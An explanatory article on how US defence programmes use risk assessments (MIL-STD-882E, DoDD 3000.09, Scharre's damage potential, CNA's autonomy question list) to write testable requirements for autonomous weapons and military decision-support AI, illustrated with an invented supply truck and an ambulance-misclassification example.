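# Using risk assessments to write requirements for autonomous weapons and defence AI

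## What are a requirement and a risk assessment in defence acquisition?

Defence acquisition is the process by which a government decides what military equipment it needs, pays companies to develop it, tests it and hands it to its forces. Early in that process, officials write requirements, which state what a system must do or be. The buyer can use them to accept or reject what the supplier delivers. Around the same time, engineers should carry out a risk assessment, an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with the system, how bad the result would be and how likely it is. Each should inform the other. For example, if a truck could tip over on a hillside, the buyer can specify how steep a slope it must cross without tipping.

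*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets the US Department of Defense's policy for autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department is now also called the Department of War. The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, provided they can select and engage a target without the operator's approval. Under the directive, a homing missile that flies at a particular group of tanks picked out by an operator is only semi-autonomous. If the operator specifies only a model of tank and the missile finds one itself, the operator has not selected the target in the directive's sense.

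A decision-support system is software that recommends a target or an action to a person, who decides. The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a stand-alone program that ranks possible targets for a headquarters. A weapon that points out possible targets but leaves the choice to its operator is semi-autonomous, and the directive does cover it. Governments have not agreed on one definition of an autonomous weapon system, so a buyer cannot assume that an ally or a foreign supplier classifies systems in the same way.

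### From a military gap to a test

*Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) describes the chain of US documents that leads from a need to a contract. The paper comes from the STAT Center of Excellence, which helps US defence programmes design their tests. An invented supply truck illustrates the chain.

Suppose planners notice a military gap, such as armoured units outrunning their fuel. An Initial Capabilities Document describes the ability the forces lack, such as delivering a given amount of fuel to a unit a given distance forward, but leaves open the method, which could be by truck, aircraft or pipeline. Once the department settles on a truck, a Capability Development Document sets out what that truck must achieve for its users, such as carrying eight tonnes of fuel for 500 kilometres without refuelling. Statements at this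 level are called capability requirements. Government officials write them, and they describe outcomes.

The programme office, the team that manages the purchase, then uses the capability requirements to write a performance specification. The specification states the results the truck must produce, the conditions in which it must produce them and the criteria for checking them, but leaves the method to the developer. The department generally prefers this to a detail specification, which would dictate materials and construction, because it gives developers room to find a better design. Once the specification is in the contract, the developer is responsible for meeting it.

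Requirements have to become more precise between the capability requirement and the performance specification. Middleton gives the example of a requirement to detect 95% of expected threats for the next ten years. This can be an acceptable capability requirement as long as another document defines the expected threats. It would be too vague for a performance specification, because the contractor needs to know exactly which threats to detect and what their characteristics are.

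Testing is either developmental or operational. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the product meets its specification. They load the truck, drive it round a track and record how far it goes before the fuel runs out. In operational testing, soldiers use the truck in realistic conditions, such as at night, in mud, in convoy or against people playing the enemy. A truck can pass developmental testing and still fail operational testing if the specification left out something the soldiers needed.

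Middleton describes the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which was the joint requirements process at the time. Pentagon leaders have since ordered it closed in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### What makes a requirement usable

Middleton points out that the US defence department has no single definition of "requirement", and the dictionary's "something wanted or needed" does not help a tester. The paper lists eight characteristics of an effective requirement. "The truck shall have good range" has almost none of them. A better requirement would be "The truck shall travel at least 500 km without refuelling, on paved road, at 60 km/h, with an eight-tonne load, in air temperatures from −20 °C to 40 °C."

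- It is specific. It covers one capability, range, and gives a definite basis for accepting or rejecting the truck.
- It is verifiable: someone can check it objectively, here by driving. Analysis, demonstration or examination would also count.
- It is clear and concise, with one possible reading whoever reads it. "Good" has as many readings as there are drivers.
- It is nearly accurate. An accurate requirement describes the capability fully, in the right units and with tolerances, and no driver holds a truck at exactly 60 km/h. "Between 55 and 65 km/h" would be better.
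- It is feasible and realistic, meaning that a company can achieve it within acceptable limits of cost, schedule, law, ethics, security and safety. A demand for 5,000 km would fail here.
- It is necessary. Without it the armoured units would still run dry, so it traces back to the original gap.
- It is consistent and not redundant, unless some other line in the specification sets a weight limit that rules out a big enough fuel tank.
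- It is explicit about the conditions in which it applies: the road, the load, the temperature.

Safety, law and ethics already appear in that list, under feasibility. By this standard, a requirement is bad if a company can meet it only by building something dangerous or unlawful, even if its numbers are exact. But people need a risk assessment to know about the danger before they can apply the standard.

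Some requirements are key performance parameters, which are attributes that the US defence department considers critical or essential to an effective military capability. The Capability Development Document lists these parameters, and each must be measurable and testable. Each has a threshold, the value the system must reach, and an objective, a better value that the users want but can do without. If the truck's range has a threshold of 500 km and an objective of 650 km, a range of 560 km is acceptable but 480 km is not.

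Testers then need measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability. A measure of performance describes the system itself, such as a truck's kilometres per tank, payload or speed. A measure of effectiveness describes the military result when people use the system in its expected surroundings, alongside everything else it depends on. For the truck, that might be the share of armoured units that get fuel before they run out. Good performance does not guarantee effectiveness, because a truck with excellent range may still fail to deliver fuel if the enemy can spot it from ten kilometres away. A measure of suitability covers how often the truck is fit for duty and how hard it is to keep running.

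### Hazard, risk and acceptance

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss such as death, injury or an unintended engagement. If designers mount a truck's fuel load too high, the truck's instability is the hazard and the driver's death in a rollover is the loss. Risk is the severity of the possible harm combined with its probability. The unstable truck is more likely to roll over on mountain tracks than on motorways, so the same hazard poses a much larger risk there.

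For an autonomous weapon system, the hazard might be that the software has classified an ambulance as a military lorry while the weapon is free to fire. The loss would be an unintended engagement, which the Department of Defense directive defines as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a weapon can cause an unintended engagement even when it hits the intended target.

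The US standard for this work is MIL-STD-882E, which covers both hardware and software. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a page on a reference site for acquisition staff, lists autonomy, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapon systems among the things a system safety process must assess. Under the standard, as AcqNotes' *System Safety* summarises it, engineers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance.

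The risk that remains after the design measures is called residual risk. The term is common, though a briefing from NDIA, the US defence industry's association, lists "residual mishap risk" as a phrase that the current revision of the standard dropped. The standard still deals with this risk in a step called risk acceptance, in which a named official formally decides to go ahead with it. Other department instructions set how senior that official must be. According to the standard's text in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, the two gravest classes. If accidents or reports from the field later show that a risk differs from the estimate, the revised risk also needs an official's acceptance.

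The user representative speaks for the forces that will operate the system. Those forces include most of the people a truck might hurt, but many of the people an autonomous weapon could hurt are bystanders, whom the representative does not speak for.

### Four things called risk

Suppose a test shows that a weapon's sensor sometimes mistakes ambulances for military lorries. At least four people will call this a risk, and they will mean different things by it.

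The programme manager uses "risk" to mean programme risk. The Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) defines a risk as a possible future event that may harm a programme's objectives for cost, schedule and performance. One sample entry is software defects that may delay the start of operational testing. The guide's scale of consequences has columns for cost, schedule and performance, but none for injury. A cost increase of 10% over the programme's baseline gets the top score of 5, and so does failure to meet a key performance parameter. The guide refers readers to the safety standard for the details of hazards. The programme manager would therefore see the ambulance problem as months of extra work on the software.

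A safety engineer means the probability that the weapon attacks an ambulance and the number of people who would die.

The directive calls for legal reviews of whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, and separately requires any AI in the weapon to follow the department's ethical principles. A weapon can work exactly as designed and still be unlawful, so a clean safety record does not show that it is lawful. Officials cannot accept illegality the way the safety standard lets them accept a small chance of an accident.

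Finally, the commander has to consider a particular mission and place, perhaps with a hospital nearby. Operational risk is the danger to the mission and to the commander's own troops, including the danger of doing nothing. The directive allows for the danger of inaction. It calls for designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failure, but explains that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Never firing would avoid the risk of hitting an ambulance, but the weapon would then also fail to stop a missile heading for a ship.

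Reducing one of these risks can raise the other. Fixing the sensor lowers the safety risk but raises the programme risk, because it takes time and money. Someone who looks only at the programme's list of risks may conclude that the fix is the problem. The Department of Defense guide partly guards against this by recommending that programmes show their high safety risks on the same chart as their other main risks when senior officials make decisions. A buyer could go further and make the safety limit a key performance parameter. Missing it would then get the top consequence score, so the programme manager would have the same reason to worry about it as the safety engineer.

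### Why timing matters

If engineers notice the danger of the truck's high-mounted load before the programme office has finished the specification, the office can add a requirement that the fully loaded truck shall remain upright on a side slope of 30%. Every company that bids must then design for it, and most will mount the load lower. Adding the requirement is close to what the guide calls risk avoidance, which can include changing requirements and specifications. The guide also urges users and buyers to talk regularly while they draft the requirements, so that they spot the high-risk ones early.

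If the danger is discovered after the company has built the truck, lowering the tank requires a redesign, more tests and probably an argument about who pays. It is cheaper to put a notice in the cab forbidding side slopes above 15%, or to have an official accept the risk. The notice reduces the risk, but it relies on a tired driver judging a slope in the dark, and it rules out some of the ground the army bought the truck to cross. Under the safety standard, eliminating the hazard is still preferred within the constraints of cost and schedule, but those constraints are now much tighter.

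Under the directive on autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve any autonomous weapon system outside certain exempt classes before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review they check, among other things, that the system's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. This review is early enough to change the design but may be too late to shape the first requirements. For programmes below the largest category, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, and engineers need requirements before they can produce a preliminary design.

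Problems found late are easier to fix when they are in software. A developer can retrain a classifier, whereas lowering a fuel tank requires a physical change. Before a system is fielded, the directive requires proof that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But retraining can't improve the weapon's camera or the operator's screen. Each change also needs new tests to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features, and if the new algorithms differ substantially from those the officials approved, the weapon has to go through senior review again.

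## How is the risk of an autonomous weapon assessed before it is built?

A weapon that hasn't been built has no accident records or test results, so engineers have to judge its risk from its planned design and use, and from experience with similar systems. US programmes do this under MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 system safety standard.

The standard sets out eight steps. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards. They then identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, list possible measures to reduce it, apply the measures they choose and check that these work. An official accepts the remaining risk, and the programme office keeps watching for new hazards once the system is in service. A tracking system open to both the contractor and the government records every hazard.

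### Severity, probability and the matrix

To assess a risk, engineers first give the hazard a severity category. One kind of harm is enough to put a hazard in a category, and environmental damage also counts, though it isn't shown here.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
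| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

A weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry could kill the ambulance crew, so the hazard is rated catastrophic. A weapon that destroyed a crowded hospital would get the same rating, because a single death is enough for the highest category on the severity scale.

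Engineers then choose a probability level. The combination of severity and probability gives the risk level.

| Probability in the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
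| Remote (D): unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E): so unlikely that people can assume it won't happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If engineers expect each weapon to hit an ambulance at some time in its life, the risk is High. A better sensor might reduce the probability to Remote and the risk to Serious, and further work might reduce the risk to Medium. A catastrophic hazard can go no lower than Medium unless the designers eliminate it, which has its own level, F. For instance, a weapon that can home in only on radar signals can't mistake an ordinary ambulance for a lorry. Under the standard, training and warnings can't move a hazard to level F.

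Under the standard, other instructions name who may accept each level of risk. The user representative must agree to any Serious or High risk and must be at the same level as the official who accepts it. A live-fire trial may need its own risk acceptance before the weapon enters service. For that acceptance, the user representative comes from the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the trial.

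The standard defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further mitigation. The matrix therefore doesn't rule out any level of risk, and a programme can go ahead even with a High risk if the right people agree to it. A requirements writer can use the matrix to prioritise hazards, since those rated High need attention before those rated Medium, but it does not give a figure for how safe the weapon has to be.

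### Where the probabilities come from

Under the standard, measured accident rates are preferable where representative data exist. Without such data, engineers use the verbal descriptions of probability. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million, and each programme must document any numerical definitions it uses.

The previous revision put Remote between one in a million and one in a thousand. A briefing published by NDIA explains that a committee chose these numbers. The scale had too few levels to move by a factor of ten each time, so the committee jumped from a thousandth to a millionth. The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions world, where it seemed unattainable. Because the band is so wide, engineers who agree that an accident is Remote may still differ by up to a factor of a thousand about how often it will happen.

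Software makes the estimate harder. Engineers can predict when a bearing will wear out because they can measure how quickly thousands of similar bearings wore out. But a target classifier's failure rate depends on the images it receives, so it can change when an army moves from a desert to a snowy town, even if nobody has changed the code. According to the standard, engineers cannot get the probability that a single software function will fail from historical data.

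### The same fault in a weapon and in an adviser

For software, engineers therefore combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. MIL-STD-882E has five software control categories:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, with no planned way to detect a failure and intervene safely before an accident.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. This category also includes displays that require an operator to take a set action immediately, where a wrong or late display would let the accident happen.
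- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete the software's command, or the software supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, there must be redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition.
- Category 4, influential: the software supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid an accident.
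- Category 5, no safety impact.

The standard's names for its software categories do not match the terms in the directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects and attacks targets while an operator watches is an autonomous weapon system under the directive, but its software may fall into the standard's semi-autonomous category.

The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, and a lower index means more work. The results below are for the ambulance fault, with severity rated catastrophic in every case.

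| Role of the target classifier | Category | Index | Work the programme must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires by itself, and nothing can intervene | 1 | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; do in-depth safety testing |
| Fires by itself, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 2 | 1 | The same |
| Advises an operator, who must act on the display at once to prevent an accident | 2 | 1 | The same |
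| Advises a person, with several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; do in-depth safety testing |
| Advises a person, who need not act to avoid an accident | 4 | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; do in-depth safety testing |

Adding an abort button to the autonomous weapon does not reduce the work required, because categories 1 and 2 both give index 1 when someone could die. Building advisory software instead of a weapon can reduce the work, but only if the programme can justify placing the software in category 3 or 4.

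Suppose a program at a headquarters recommends the ambulance as a target and an officer decides whether to attack. The recommendation could lead to a death, which makes it safety-critical information and points to category 3. The programme manager might argue for category 4 because nobody gets hurt if the officer does nothing, but that category is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and an officer who sees only the program's own label and confidence score is hardly independent of it. Separate live video and an up-to-date map of hospitals would better support choosing category 3. Without such safeguards, the cautious choice is to treat the program like the weapon and do the work for index 1.

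If the programme skips any of the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The manager then has to decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that an official can accept a High risk. The recorded level is Serious for index 2 and Medium for index 3.

The index gives a requirements writer a level of rigour to put in the contract: "The contractor shall analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code of the target classifier and conduct in-depth safety-specific testing." A government reviewer can check whether the contractor did this, but a contractor can do all of it and still deliver a classifier that mistakes too many ambulances for lorries. Analysing code also reveals less about a classifier that learned from examples, because most of its behaviour comes from numerical values learned in training. In *Adapted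 Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) presented work at the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command on adapting the risk assessment for such software, including how to collect the safety data.

### Is there a newer standard?

The department has amended MIL-STD-882E but does not appear to have replaced it. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of standards, lists the amended version as active and the latest. A joint working group has been reviewing the standard since 2021, and by October 2024 its technical members had found 62 gaps in it, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). The Air Force would write a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in stages if the group recommended it and the department's standardisation council approved.

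The department's Change 1, issued in September 2023, brought civilian harm into the standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) traces the change to a departmental plan for reducing civilian casualties. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch and a warhead with adjustable power. Programmes must identify the requirements that apply to a system and put them in its specification, and the standard's examples now include requirements for reducing civilian harm. None of the changes Hales lists alters the severity categories, the highest of which is still set at one death.

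### How much harm before someone can stop it

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) offers a way to distinguish a weapon that could make one wrong attack from a weapon that could make fifty. Scharre sets aside law and ethics and assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions. A failure is any behaviour that the operator did not intend, whether the cause is a bug, bad weather or a hacker. Scharre focuses on the weapon's damage potential, which is the damage it could do after it starts to fail and before a human can correct it.

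Damage potential depends on what the weapon attacks, what warhead it uses, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a human needs to stop it. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and fires one every two minutes, and its operator needs six minutes to notice a fault and stop it. The drone could make about three wrong attacks before being stopped. If the radio link fails, the operator cannot stop it, and it could make eight. If twenty drones have the same fault and no link, they could make 160.

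Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, and supposes that all of them use the same seeker and the same faulty software.

The first is HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. Its operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar, so it has little time or space to find a wrong target. The second is Harpy, which can circle for more than two and a half hours while it searches a wide area. It is more likely to find a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it destroys itself in its first attack. The other two are hypothetical drones that return to base. One sends each target to a human for approval, so the human can halt the attacks after the first mistake. The other attacks without approval and could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

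A mistake by any of the four could kill someone, so all four fall in the same severity category under the US standard. Scharre's comparison distinguishes between them without an estimate of how often the seeker fails. It also shows what the operator can judge. Someone firing a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands in a town, while someone launching a Harpy can consider only whether radars in the area are generally worth attacking.

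The time needed to stop a weapon includes the time needed to understand what has gone wrong. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where the first failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was shut, because a repair tag hid its indicator, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open, because its indicator was broken. A test that measures only how quickly a weapon obeys an abort command would leave out most of a delay like this.

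A requirements writer can turn each factor into a limit. The weapon could carry fewer missiles, stop attacking after a set time or stay inside a set area, and commanders could restrict how many weapons with the same software operate at once. Each limit also makes the weapon less useful. The writer can't decide how much usefulness to give up from damage potential alone, particularly since Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control.

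### Who is in reach, and how good is the evidence

Both methods concentrate on the weapon. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give equal attention to the people around it. Their framework is meant for international regulation, but a buyer can use it too. They adapt it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A storm does more harm where many people live, where their houses are weak and where nobody has planned an evacuation, and a similar breakdown works for weapons. It has four parts, which the framework calls determinants:

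- Hazard is the source of the harm. For an autonomous weapon it includes the warhead, the range and the reliability of target recognition.
- Exposure is everyone and everything within reach, such as ambulance crews, nearby troops, bridges and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes them easier to harm. Soldiers may have too little training or rely on the weapon too much, and civilians may be unable to leave the area.
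- Response is whatever reduces the risk, such as a geofence (an electronic boundary that the weapon must not cross), remote deactivation, a time limit or an outside audit.

The factors within these parts can make one another worse. For example, jamming the radio link prevents operators from deactivating the weapon remotely, so it can keep attacking, perhaps near people who can't move away. Blanchard and colleagues also include outside pressures, such as politicians who rush a weapon into use before engineers have fully tested it. They count the risks of regulation too, since an overly strict rule could block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

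Users of the framework then place the risk on a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each combination is rated negligible, low, high or extreme. The matrix is meant as an illustration and should not be copied unchanged into a weapons programme. It rates an event of the gravest severity as low risk if the likelihood is 20% or less. It also doesn't specify whether the likelihood applies to one flight or a whole war, and most buyers would find a one-in-ten chance of killing an ambulance crew on each flight intolerable.

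Assessors can adjust each likelihood for the strength of the evidence behind it. They grade the evidence as strong, medium or weak, according to the available data, the assumptions, how well people understand the system and whether experts agree. If they estimate the likelihood of a wrong attack at up to 20% from weak evidence, they may treat it as seriously as a likelihood of 20–40% based on strong evidence. For the gravest harms, that raises the risk rating from low to high. A requirements writer can respond by asking for the missing evidence, such as results from trials in snow, or by limiting the weapon to conditions for which good evidence exists.

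The last step is to decide how much risk the community will tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (Iₓ × Wₓ) / (Cᵧ × Wᵧ)

Here Iₓ is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Cᵧ is how important the weapon is, in the situation, to a competing interest such as national security. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. A higher result, W, favours protecting the principle. For instance, if the general weights are equal, the interference scores 4 and the importance scores 2, then W is 2 and the principle should take priority. If the importance rises to 8, W falls to 0.5 and the result favours the weapon.

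The formula has no suggested scores, because states have not agreed on risk levels and people could see any numbers as arbitrary. It can therefore help people find out where they disagree, but it can't resolve the disagreement. A weapon can be rated broadly acceptable, acceptable under certain conditions or unacceptable. A requirements writer turns those conditions into limits on use.

### Missing data, enemies, fleets and trust

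The software index lets engineers decide how carefully to examine a classifier without knowing how often it will fail. But officials still have to accept the risk of the complete weapon, and under the standard that risk has a probability level, which depends on the classifier's unknown failure rate. More testing would only partly solve this problem. Scharre cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so it would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most might be harmless, but testers can't be sure which ones are. Eight F-22 fighters once suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

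Ordinary accident rates are unreliable against an enemy because they assume that nobody is trying to cause the accident. Suppose a classifier makes a certain mistake in one image out of a million. An enemy who discovers which paint pattern triggers the mistake can paint it on every vehicle, and the one-in-a-million rate no longer predicts how often the mistake will happen. Scharre describes an experiment in which image classifiers identified static-like patterns as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Blanchard and colleagues list such attacks among their hazards, but an assessor still has to give them a likelihood. It is safer to assume that a capable enemy will find the weakness and to use damage potential to limit the consequences.

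Damage potential is also the best of these tools for faults that a whole fleet has in common. If 1,000 weapons each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a campaign, and they fail independently, the army should expect about one failure, and the chance of more than five is below one in a thousand. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, every weapon will fail in one campaign out of 1,000 and none will fail in the other 999. The probability for each weapon and the average number of failures are the same in both cases. The standard has separate verbal descriptions for a single item and a fleet, but they describe how often accidents happen, and neither they nor the severity scale can show that 1,000 weapons might fail together. Scharre points out that human soldiers rarely all make exactly the same mistake.

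In Scharre's comparison, a human who approves each target limits the damage, provided that the human has enough information to make a real decision. That protection weakens when the soldiers all take advice from the same software. If a decision-support system labels ambulances as lorries at ten headquarters, ten officers may approve attacks on them. Blanchard and colleagues treat over-reliance as a vulnerability, and under the US standard, over-trust can undermine the safeguards that justified a less demanding software category. We can't tell from any of this how often officers will reject bad advice. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how people and software control a system together, can help engineers look for reasons why officers might approve it. To measure the problem, testers would have to give trained officers wrong recommendations under realistic time pressure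 and count how many they approve.

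## How does a list of risks become a set of requirements?

After engineers assess a weapon's risks, they have to turn those risks into requirements that a contractor can build to and a tester can check. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen tried to make this easier for autonomous systems in general in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021). They wrote the study at CNA, an independent research organisation that serves the US Navy. Two Navy offices sponsored it, but its conclusions are CNA's own.

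Under the US Department of Defense's five ethical principles, AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A contractor can't tell from the word "traceable" what to build. The department's definition calls for people to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but a buyer and a contractor could disagree about what is appropriate. Stumborg and colleagues wanted to replace such words with questions that have definite answers. Engineers could reword the questions as requirements, and commanders could use them as a checklist before a mission.

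The study covers "intelligent autonomous systems", abbreviated to IAS. The term includes unarmed vehicles and decision-support systems as well as weapons.

### From 4,641 concerns to 565 questions

The Navy had given the team a list of topics from expert discussions, but the team started from written sources instead and noted the concerns it found in almost 200 documents. Some of these came from campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, and others from governments and armed forces. The team also read about self-driving cars and about software that helps decide who gets a loan or parole. It included facial recognition because that software had already caused harm and, like a weapon, picks one person out of a crowd for further action.

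The result was a spreadsheet with 4,641 entries. Many were duplicates, because several analysts had worked in parallel, and the team removed these largely by hand. It split up entries that contained more than one idea. It also deleted:

- concerns that autonomy does not introduce, however important they are
- concerns that autonomy does introduce but that are not legal or ethical
- safeguards that deal only with concerns like these
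- concerns that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on.

Stumborg and colleagues don't report how many entries they deleted for each reason, so it is hard to judge what the list lost. Removing untestable concerns makes sense for a list that will feed into contracts. But some people object to autonomous weapons because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. No accuracy test could answer that objection, so it can't become a line in a specification. It is still relevant to whether the government should buy the weapon. A programme that copies this method could keep untestable concerns on a separate list for the officials who make that decision.

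The team did not apply the rule strictly. For example, it kept the question of whether repeated use of an autonomous weapon will numb its operator to killing, which would be very hard to test before anyone has used the weapon.

Leaving out technical concerns is also a problem, because a fault that looks purely technical can raise legal and ethical issues. A navigation fault, for example, could make a drone stray into a town and attack the wrong lorry. A programme that uses the list therefore still needs the hazard analysis in the department's safety standard.

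The team sorted the remaining 565 questions into 13 groups:

| Group | What the questions are about |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Whether everyone uses terms in the same way |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Whether a person is accountable at every moment of an operation |
| Degree of autonomy | Whether people can increase or reduce the system's autonomy |
| Necessity of autonomy | Whether the military advantage justifies the risk |
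| Command and control | How people keep control, and what happens if they lose it |
| Presence of persons and objects protected from the use of force | Whether the system can identify them and avoid harming them |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Where the data, software and hardware came from, and who changed them |
| Operational audit logs | What the system records during a mission |
| Human-machine teaming | How the system and its operator work together |
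| Test and evaluation adequacy | Whether the tests resemble the conditions of use |
| Autonomy training and education | Whether developers, commanders and operators understand the system |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Whether conditions may change over a long or distant mission |
| Civil and natural rights | Bias, privacy and people's right to challenge decisions |

Three of the questions show how much they vary:

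- "Can the IAS distinguish between retreating and surrendering enemy forces?" (protected persons and objects)
- "Does the IAS record all commands it receives?" (operational audit logs)
- "Can the IAS detect human user complacency?" (human-machine teaming)

Finally, the team sent the list to defence experts from organisations that review, test or introduce autonomous systems. Some objected to questions that contradicted their organisation's position. Stumborg and colleagues kept these questions because they wanted to collect the concerns of groups that disagree, and because CNA has no authority to settle the disagreements.

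A buyer can't paste the list into a contract and expect the lines to form a consistent set of requirements. For example, separate questions cover whether a system that loses contact with its commander can continue its mission, wait where it is, return to base or destroy itself. A drone could have all four abilities, but the contract would have to specify which one it uses and when.

### How a programme manager would use the list

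Stumborg and colleagues propose that the programme manager read the whole list and discard the questions that don't apply to the system. The manager then consults the department's oversight boards and sorts the rest into thresholds, which are essential, and objectives, which are not. If the programme can't afford to meet a threshold requirement, it has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept the extra risk, or stop.

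Suppose the system is a drone that searches for enemy lorries far from the sea. The manager can discard the question about recognising shipwrecked people. Recognising medical emblems becomes a threshold requirement. Recognising surrender would be valuable, but the manager doubts that the developers can achieve it within the budget, so it becomes an objective. The money runs out before they attempt it, and the army ends up with a drone that can't recognise surrender. The risk passes to the commander, who could keep the drone away from places where enemy troops are likely to give up, or decide not to use it.

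Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who sorts the questions this way accepts some risks "tacitly". The safety standard is stricter because it requires formal risk acceptance. A programme could combine the two procedures: record why it discarded each question, and require an official's signature for every objective the developers miss. Otherwise, the commander may never learn that someone considered surrender and left it out of the requirements.

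For a commander, the answer to a question can change from one mission to the next. Asked whether a drone can report malfunctions to its operator, a commander may answer yes on a test range and no near an enemy jammer, for the same drone. When an answer reveals more risk, the decision-maker should find an alternative, reduce the risk or consider whether to take responsibility for it, according to CNA's *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Unlike the commander, the programme manager can pay for a radio link that is harder to jam.

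### Turning a question into a requirement

Stumborg and colleagues give an example of how a question becomes a requirement. They start with the question of whether the system can recognise symbols that mark protected people and objects, "such as a Red Cross or Red Crescent". The requirement begins "The IAS shall recognize symbols" and otherwise keeps the question's wording.

This requirement only rewords the risk. If the contractor hangs a clean Red Cross flag ten metres from the camera on a sunny day and the software identifies it, the contractor can claim to have met the requirement. If the army's testers then try a muddy ambulance two kilometres away in the rain and the software misses it, they can claim that the contractor has failed. The wording of the requirement doesn't settle who is right.

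Of the eight characteristics of an effective requirement in Middleton, the sentence clearly has one. It is necessary, because a weapon that can't recognise medical emblems may attack ambulances. It has problems with the other seven:

- Specific: "such as" leaves the set of symbols open. The contractor can't tell whether to include the red crystal, which is another medical emblem, or the blue shield that marks cultural sites.
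- Clear and concise: "recognize" could mean finding a cross in the picture or working out that the whole vehicle is protected.
- Accurate: there is no limit on how many emblems the software may miss, or on how often it may see an emblem that isn't there. A false recognition could make the weapon spare an enemy tank.
- Explicit: the sentence gives no distance, light, weather or viewing angle, and doesn't cover emblems that are dirty, torn or partly hidden.
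- Verifiable: without those limits and conditions, a tester can't say when the system has failed.
- Feasible and realistic: nobody can judge this before they know the conditions. A thermal camera may barely show a painted cross, because the paint is about as warm as the metal around it.
- Consistent and not redundant: another question is about detecting an enemy who misuses an ambulance as military transport. If both questions become requirements, the contractor needs to know what the system should do when soldiers with rifles climb out of a marked ambulance.

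The sentence also leaves out what the system must do next. A weapon that recognised the emblem, recorded it and fired anyway would comply. A separate question in the study is whether the system can identify ambulances and "not intentionally harm" them. But a tester can't examine a machine's intentions, so the contract needs to describe an action, such as withholding fire.

Here is an illustration of a more testable version, with invented numbers.

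The requirement applies when a vehicle has a red cross, red crescent or red crystal at least one metre across on the side facing the sensor, and is between 200 and 1,500 metres away in daylight, with visibility of at least three kilometres. Dirt, damage or other objects may hide up to 30% of the emblem.

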